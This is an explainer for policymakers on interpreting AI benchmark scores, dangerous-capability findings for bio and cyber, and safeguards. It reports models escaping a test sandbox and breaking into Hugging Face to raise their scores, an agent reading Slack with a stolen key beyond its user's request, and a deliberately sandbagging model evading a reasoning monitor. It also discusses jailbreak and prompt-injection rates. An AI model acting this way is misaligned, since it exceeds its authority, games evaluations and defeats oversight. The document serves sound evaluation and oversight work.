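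Published scores can also change after the launch. According to TNW, a Fortune reporter compared saved copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found five altered figures. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The maths benchmark score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Sol's score on ExploitBench, the hacking test, doubled to 11.5%, which it reached at a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Some of the changes favoured competitors, and a representative of the AI company Snorkel told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. An aide who quotes a score in a memo should save a dated copy of the page.

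The most useful request to a developer is to run the old model under the new conditions and publish both results. This is a modest amount of work for a company that still has the old model.

### How much could be chance

Even with identical conditions, two scores can differ by luck. Take again the invented benchmark of 500 chemistry questions, on which a model got 400 right. If the testers had written another 500 questions of the same kind and difficulty, the model would probably have got 390 or 410 of them. The standard error is the typical size of that difference between the score and the model's true success rate. To find it, multiply the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones, divide by the number of questions, and take the square root:

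√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The true rate lies within two standard errors of the score about 95 times in 100. Here, that range is roughly 76% to 84%. With only 43 questions, the same 80% score would have a standard error of 6.1 points and a range of 68% to 92%. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error.

The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone, because luck affects both. On the 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a rival with 83% is not clearly ahead. A gap of about five points would be more convincing. If both models answered the same questions, the developer has the data to compare them question by question and detect smaller gaps, and an official can ask for the result.

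The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. A perfect score would have a standard error of zero, which would wrongly imply that the model could never fail. When a test produces no failures, statisticians use a rough rule that the true failure rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of attempts. A model with no failures in 100 attempts could therefore still have a failure rate of 3%.

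On a small test, solving a few more problems can raise a score by several points. FrontierMath is a set of original and very hard maths problems from Epoch AI, and its hardest level, Tier 4, has 43 problems. Two of them are public, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that scores normally use only the 41 private ones. Each of those is worth 2.4 percentage points, so a model that leads by five points has solved two more problems.

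Repeated runs of the same model also vary. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six. Across both runs, it solved eight different problems (17%). A developer that gave the model two attempts and counted a success in either would report the higher figure, even though the model had not improved.

OpenAI announced a score of 98% for Astra on Tier 4, which corresponds to one missed problem. The record in March was GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, but that was on an earlier version of the test. In June Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro had been right on all 12 corrected problems and received no credit for them, its revised score would be at most 30 out of 41, or 73%. Simple arithmetic therefore shows that the corrections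 can't explain the whole rise to 98%.

### Contaminated, faulty and exhausted tests

A benchmark is contaminated if the model's training data included its questions or answers. OpenAI compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. Those students may not memorise every answer, but they will do better than students who never saw the material.

The comparison comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a February audit of a benchmark that was then standard in launch tables. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair jobs from public software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it passes if the result satisfies tests that it can't see. Since the projects are public, so are the original repairs. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash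 about each job. For some of the jobs, all three could reproduce either the original repair or exact details of the wording. Given only a job's reference number, Gemini produced the repair with its line numbers.

The auditors also checked the tests. They took 138 jobs that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the jobs. The most common flaw was that the hidden tests required something the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name, and so rejected repairs that worked.

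The 59.4% applies only to the 138 jobs audited, and amounts to about 82 jobs, or 16% of the full 500. The auditors picked those 138 because o3 struggled with them, so the jobs they didn't audit are probably in better condition. If nobody could solve the 82 jobs without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best model had 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That gain is a little more than two standard errors of the difference, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but either skill or memory could account for it. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the test increasingly reflected how much of it the models had seen in training.

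OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. In one review, AI agents supervised by humans found 200 faulty tasks, and in another, engineers found 249. Meanwhile, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%, so models must have been passing some of them.

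Part of the explanation is that some tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Copying may also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' recorded histories. Faulty items can therefore push a score up as well as down, and an official can't correct for them by adding a few points. OpenAI competes on these tests and has an interest in which ones people trust. But it listed its own model among the contaminated models and reversed its advice within five months, which makes the audits more believable.

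Benchmarks in other subjects also contain errors. A 2025 Aspen Digital primer for policymakers cites research that found wrong or unsupportable answers to about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Before the June corrections to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

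Keeping some questions from the developer partly protects against contamination. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, but Epoch withholds others. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it couldn't. This is reassuring because contamination would produce the opposite pattern, but with so few problems, chance could have greatly affected the result.

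A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it can no longer separate them. A release that doesn't raise a saturated score may still be a large advance. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem in METR's time horizons. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, and METR can't tell where its ability ends without tasks that it fails.

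Testers respond with harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, and models did worse on the judgment tasks. When asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

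*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of 68 mathematics problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem, and a computer program checks the proofs. This meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison, and a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found. Astra, which had missed one problem on Tier 4, scored 3%, or about two of the 68 problems.

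### Looking up a score in Evaluation Cards

An official can check some of these points without writing to anyone. Evaluation Cards is a free website that collects published test results and shows what information is missing from them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), a paper by the site's creators, describes a collection of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The site attaches four signals to these results.

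| Signal | What it tells a reader | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the published settings are enough for someone else to rerun the test | Covers only a few basic settings |
| Completeness | How much of a benchmark's documentation exists, such as its purpose, scoring and known weaknesses | Counts what people filled in, not how good it is |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and which risks the benchmark touches | Relies on what the reporting party says about its own relationship to the developer |
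| Comparability | Whether several reports of one result agree, and where their settings differ | Uses the same 5% threshold for every test and ignores chance |

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. The website's guide, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, gives the share with complete setup documentation as about 3%. Results from tests of agents never included the plan or limits of the run. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers reported none.

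These numbers don't mean that 97% of scores are wrong. The site takes its results partly from leaderboards, and a setting missing there may appear in a system card. The guide advises readers to treat an undisclosed detail as a claim the developer intentionally did not make. The data don't support that inference, but a missing detail is a reason to ask about it.

When more than one organisation reports a score for the same model and benchmark, the scores often disagree. Of 181 such sets of results, 94 differed by more than the 5% threshold. This comparison was impossible for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, because only one party had reported a score. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, because a difference of three problems is enough to trigger the warning on a test as small as Tier 4. The threshold can also miss real differences, such as a three-point gap on a test with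 thousands of questions.

An official looking up a model starts with the "documented" badge on its page, which gives the share of the model's results that have full documentation. In the guide's example, this is 36%, or 14 of 39 results. The section "Who reports what" separates the developer's own results from outsiders' results, by subject. In the same example, 69% of results came from outsiders, but some subjects had no outside results, and the guide advises against relying on the developer's numbers there without corroboration. The section on benchmark coverage lists the areas anyone has tested, so an official can use it to look for missing safety tests. The completeness signal in the paper measures only how well people have documented each benchmark, although the guide describes it as if it covered missing safety tests.

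A reader checking a claim about a particular test can use that benchmark's page, which has a short card on what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended users. The collection changes, so a memo should give the date of the version it used.

The site doesn't rank models, certify them as safe or compliant, estimate missing values, or replace an audit. An official can responsibly write that on a given date a certain share of a model's results had full documentation, or that the collection held no fairness tests for it. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the model is unsafe, or to trust a high score because its documentation is complete. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people, including policy staff, whose reactions were mostly positive, but there is not yet a systematic study of how well officials use the site.

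## Reading findings on dangerous capabilities

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone start an epidemic, so developers test something harmless that resembles part of the task and infer the danger from the result. A finding about danger therefore depends on more assumptions than a score on a chemistry test does, and an official can ask about each of them.

### From a threat scenario to a determination

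*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a sequence that developers commonly follow. The developer and outside experts describe how an attack might happen, decide which abilities would make it possible, and test the model for them. One finding in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the whole sequence. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as "High", the lower of its two danger levels, in biology and chemistry.

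In the threat scenario from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a person with basic technical training uses the model to create a known biological or chemical threat. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An official should ask who the imagined attacker is and how much harm counts. A finding about novices doesn't show what a state laboratory could do with the model, and a model below every threshold could still help someone injure a dozen people.

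Next, the developer chooses a test to stand in for the scenario. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is laboratory skill, especially the knowledge people gain only by doing the work. It gave Astra four sets of questions about laboratory procedures, most of them about experiments that had gone wrong. The official can ask why the developer thinks laboratory skill is a main obstacle, and what would still stop an attacker who had overcome it.

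The developer then has to draw out the model's full ability, a process testers call elicitation. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on dangerous questions even if it knows the answers. Developers deal with this by testing a version that doesn't refuse, or by counting each refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI reported the scores both ways for the four question sets.

| Question set | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
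|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

An indicative threshold is a score that the developer sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a danger level. OpenAI based its thresholds on how human experts did on the same questions. It reports that Astra passed three of the four, but that is true only if refusals count as correct answers. Without that adjustment, Astra passed two. On the tacit knowledge set, the adjustment adds the equivalent of 16 questions out of 60, which moves Astra from clearly below the threshold to clearly above it. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but another developer might not. An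 official should ask which version of the model the developer tested, what tools and how much computing power it used, and how it scored refusals.

Even a careful test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI acknowledges, because someone may later find a better way to use it. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of dangerous-knowledge questions and to hide that it was doing so. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all the deliberate errors by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbagged in the real danger tests. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a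 model that tried to sandbag, which makes a low score less reassuring than it used to be.

In the last step, the determination, OpenAI's framework has an internal Safety Advisory Group weigh the test results along with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI noted that two of the tests Astra passed might be saturated and that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. An official should ask what evidence went against the decision and what result would have changed it.

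OpenAI also tested Astra against the higher biological level, Critical. It used four tests of biological design, three of them new, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a protein's function, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI writes that the thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set and describes them as preliminary. It based them on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, in one case, a statistical baseline. So an official should also ask whether the developer set the threshold before it saw the score.

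### The main types of test

Question sets like these cost little to run, and a developer can repeat them for every model. They measure what a model knows but not how much that knowledge would help an attacker.

A developer can also compare the new model with an earlier one that it has already judged safe to release without special safeguards. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer may reasonably stop testing there. This comparison is sensible for smaller models, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over. It can also miss a new kind of ability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can help with laboratory work in a new way, perhaps by interpreting images. Such a model may need thorough testing even if its general scores are unremarkable. An official should ask when and how the developer assessed the earlier model.

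In a simulated task, the model has to carry out part of an attack in an isolated environment. This resembles a real attack more closely than a quiz does, though how closely depends on how realistic the environment is.

A human uplift trial, which compares people who use the model with people who don't, is the most direct test of whether a model helps an attacker. But it is slow and expensive, and the participants' abilities affect the results. An explainer for policymakers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a RAND study of biological attack planning in which participants' expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a model. The official should find out how many people took part, how skilled they were, and what the group without the model was allowed to use.

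Developers often start with cheap tests, such as question sets, and use expensive ones on models for which the cheap tests can't rule out dangerous capabilities. If a developer calls a leading model safe based on question sets alone, policymakers can reasonably ask why it didn't test further.

### A simulated attack on a company network

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated task that AISI built, called The Last Ones. The task is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In the first round of testing, in spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, and the next best model,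 Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had managed before. An official reading a test result should therefore ask which version the testers had and whether customers get the same one, since different versions may share a name.

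One success in ten runs is enough to show that a model can do something, but ten runs are a poor guide to how often it will succeed. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which is further evidence that it is stronger, but an aide shouldn't write that its success rate doubled.

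The exact success rate matters less if an attacker can try again. At 30% per attempt, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, which was true in the simulation. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In a defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the staff and spoil the next four. The simulated attacker also started with access to the network, which a real one would first have to get.

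AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but it can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In one respect, the test probably understated the model's ability, because its results were still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit. The result's relevance to a public agency depends on which kind of network the agency has. A town hall with outdated software and nobody reading the logs is closer to the simulation than a large bank is.

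In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used the simulations to compare open-weight models with the leading closed ones. The simulations still had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the 32 steps of The Last Ones. That simulation is therefore close to saturated, and AISI is developing harder tests with active defences.

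### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

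The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is one person and isn't statistically significant. But with only nine completions, a trial of this size would more likely than not have missed even a doubling of the success rate, so it would be wrong to report that the trial found models to be no help.

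There are signs that the models did help a little. The group with access to them had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The true effect could be anything from reducing that chance by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half, with a modest increase the most likely. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

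An official can say from this evidence that the leading models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help with laboratory work over eight weeks, and that a very large effect is unlikely. The trial doesn't show how much later models help, including Astra, which came out more than a year after the trial began. Astra's high scores on biology questions can't show this either, because the models in the trial were chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, and those scores did not lead to more completed work.

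A developer also can't use the trial to show that a newer model is safe. The models in the trial often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a later model might not make these mistakes. Users may also have become better at getting help from a model. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which may no longer be true. Officials can't draw conclusions from the trial about trained biologists or well-funded teams. If a developer cites it in support of a current model, an official should ask for a similar trial with that model.

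### How OpenAI and Anthropic define their levels

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve developers, nine of which use capability thresholds. The definitions specify who receives help and what the help allows them to do. The Anthropic levels in this table, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, are the older ones that METR quotes. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

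| Level | Who gets help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A person with basic relevant technical training | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone with laboratory equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain such weapons and use them |
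| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Develop such weapons much more effectively, for example by designing new ones or greatly speeding up existing work |

The names of the levels aren't comparable across companies. In Microsoft's framework, a model is at the "critical" level if it makes developing and delivering a known weapon significantly easier for a low-skilled person. OpenAI would call a similar ability "High". An aide comparing two system cards should compare the definitions of the levels and ignore the names.

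The definitions also use different baselines. OpenAI defines its High level by comparison with the tools available in 2021, while Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet of 2025. A new model that helps no more than last year's can still be High under OpenAI's definition, because both may help much more than the tools people had in 2021.

Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-2 is the higher level and concerns novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but that it had not crossed CB-2.

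Both statements can be true, because a model might save an expert team months of work on a known weapon and still be unable to help it design a new one. But the older framework's CBRN-4 definition listed faster work on existing processes as an example of what would count, so the same evidence might have come closer to reaching that level. A legislator concerned about state programmes should pay more attention to Anthropic's statement about significant help than to the formal threshold, and ask what kind of help the company meant and how close the model came to CB-2.

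### What the developer's wording commits it to

"Cannot rule out" means that the developer doesn't have enough evidence to say the model is below the threshold, not that the model has reached it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework commits it to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination. OpenAI went further by pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and starting to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. An official who reads this phrase should ask which test would settle the question, when the developer will run it, and what work has stopped in the meantime.

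If a developer treats a model as having reached a capability level "as a precaution", it applies the safeguards for that level without claiming that the model has the ability. OpenAI did this with Astra in biology. The safeguards should be the same as for a confirmed finding, and an official can hold the developer to them, but the decision does not prove that Astra can help a novice make a weapon. A promise to prepare is a weaker commitment than a precautionary decision or a confirmed finding. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. That commits it to getting ready, but not to applying the High safeguards to any particular model.

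A finding of "threshold not reached" needs the most scrutiny, because it means the developer doesn't have to apply the safeguards for that level. OpenAI made this finding about Astra's ability to speed up AI research. Astra would reach the High level if its effect were like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In one test, Astra solved 78% of 41 real problems from the company's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI judged this to be below its indicative threshold. That may surprise readers, who should ask what the threshold was, who chose it, and whether more computing or better software would have taken Astra past it. The finding can also go out of date without a new release, as the second version of Mythos Preview shows.

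### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a determination in less than four weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did meet it, the first of the company's models to be given that level. OpenAI released Astra two days later, restricting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

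A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Most of the published evidence concerns the first. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and ordinary research tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it found previously unknown flaws in a protected operating system and used one to gain full control of the system from an ordinary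 user's account.

The security company Irregular tested Astra independently. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two such targets in detail, so a strict reader could say the evidence falls slightly short. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which seems right given what Astra did to the browser. But telling a committee that Astra can break into anything would overstate the evidence. OpenAI's experts also ran it at a very high effort setting with up to 64 copies working together, which few attackers could afford to do for long.

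It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework's requirements for this level. The 2025 framework commits the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI also wrote there that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It then declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

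That phrase comes from the framework, and critics had already objected that it was vague. A forum post on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the sections on safeguards commit the company to little because they don't say how confident it must be that the safeguards work. A legislator could ask OpenAI for the written standard it applied to Astra, the date it adopted that standard, and a list of the work done on Astra before that date.

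## Judging safeguards and the model's own conduct

A model with a dangerous ability isn't necessarily dangerous to release. OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical in cybersecurity. Both decisions can be right, provided few people can access the most dangerous abilities, the safeguards work, and the model follows its instructions.

### Misuse and unauthorised action

Severe harm can occur if a malicious person uses the model to prepare an attack, or if the model does something that nobody authorised. OpenAI wrote before the launch that it had to guard against both.

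Refusals and identity checks are meant to stop malicious people. They do little for a caseworker who makes an honest request and whose agent goes further than she asked. In a simulation of engineering work at OpenAI, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, which the user had not asked it to do. A model that followed every instruction, however, would offer no protection against misuse, because it would follow a criminal's instructions too. An aide who reads that a new model is "safer" should find out whether the developer means that it is harder to misuse or less likely to go beyond what its user asked.

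The best-known case of unauthorised action is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI was running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on a benchmark of hacking tasks, with their refusals reduced for the test. The models were supposed to work inside a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for data that would raise their scores. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI announced about a week later that its models were responsible.

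Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to press reports that the models had "gone rogue". In her view, they were pursuing a badly specified goal with the tools and access that OpenAI had given them. Whichever view is right, a law that required testing before release would not have prevented the break-in, because the harm happened during a test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September, all about models that reached real organisations during testing.

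Pre-release tests also tend to look for failures that somebody has already seen. After the break-in, OpenAI wrote its test of whether a model attacks forbidden targets. AISI calls how to spot new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

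### What each safeguard does, and the evidence for it

Developers combine several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. The main ones are trained refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring.

Refusals are part of the model itself. Testers measure how often the model complies with jailbreaks, which are prompts that people or other AI models write to get forbidden help. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the product's other safeguards, so the results measure only the model's refusals. Half of the fixed set of prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned the test. A developer should also report how many harmless requests the model refuses. When Hugging Face was analysing the July attack, it ran into the guardrails of American models and used an open-weight Chinese model instead,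 according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

A refusal rate means little unless you also know how many attempts an attacker can make. One of OpenAI's tests covers prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If each attempt were independent, the remaining 0.21% failure rate would give someone who tried 1,000 times an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The testing company Gray Swan used its own collection of 1,810 attacks and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. It estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Astra is clearly more resistant than Sol, but an agency that lets it read incoming email should still plan for a successful attack.

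Filters, also called classifiers, are programs separate from the model. Useful evidence about a filter includes the share of harmful requests it blocks, the share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake, and whether the attacks used to test it were new to the people who built it.

The time skilled outsiders need to defeat the safeguards is also informative. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safety rules in general. AISI's testers needed minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, about 40 times as long. They still got past every system they tested, and Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that protection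 varied wildly. Several hours of work will deter a casual user but probably not an organised group. The figures also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

Account checks limit who can use an ability. OpenAI restricts access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and has trained the model to refuse more requests when the company has flagged the user as a possible high risk. The evidence for these checks is administrative, so officials are unusually well placed to judge it. They can ask how many people applied, how many the developer turned down, how it confirmed their identities and how quickly it can cut someone off. These measures don't work for open-weight models, but a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found in October that this was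 effective for protein models, though further training by users might undo it.

Monitoring means watching what the model and its users do, and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which automated reviewers read a model's reasoning and actions and pass serious cases to people. When OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident through it, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what this incident looked like, so a real event in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

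Testing each safeguard separately doesn't show how well they work together. Suppose that, in separate tests, the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 90%. Together they let through only 1% if the requests that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter. If the same wording gets past both, as much as 10% gets through. Officials should therefore ask for a test of all the safeguards together, set up as they will be for customers.

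The residual risk then depends on how often the combined safeguards fail, how many people try, and how much damage one successful attempt would do. OpenAI's November post mentions new "safety cases", which AISI defines as structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. A reader without technical training can list a safety case's assumptions, such as that the filters stay on, and ask what happens if one is false.

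### Safeguards off and the product as shipped

Testers often switch safeguards off to measure what a model could do if those safeguards failed or if someone stole the weights. Tests of the shipped product measure what a customer can get from it today. Both are useful, but an official has to know which kind of test produced a published result.

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, this network had no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 successes in 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 in 12 for GPT-6.2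 Astra. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The simulated company had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to alarms, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In TRT Haber's Turkish report, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model has stricter safeguards and requires an additional security review for wider access. This is a fair point about the product, but it doesn't contradict AISI, which was measuring the model's ability.

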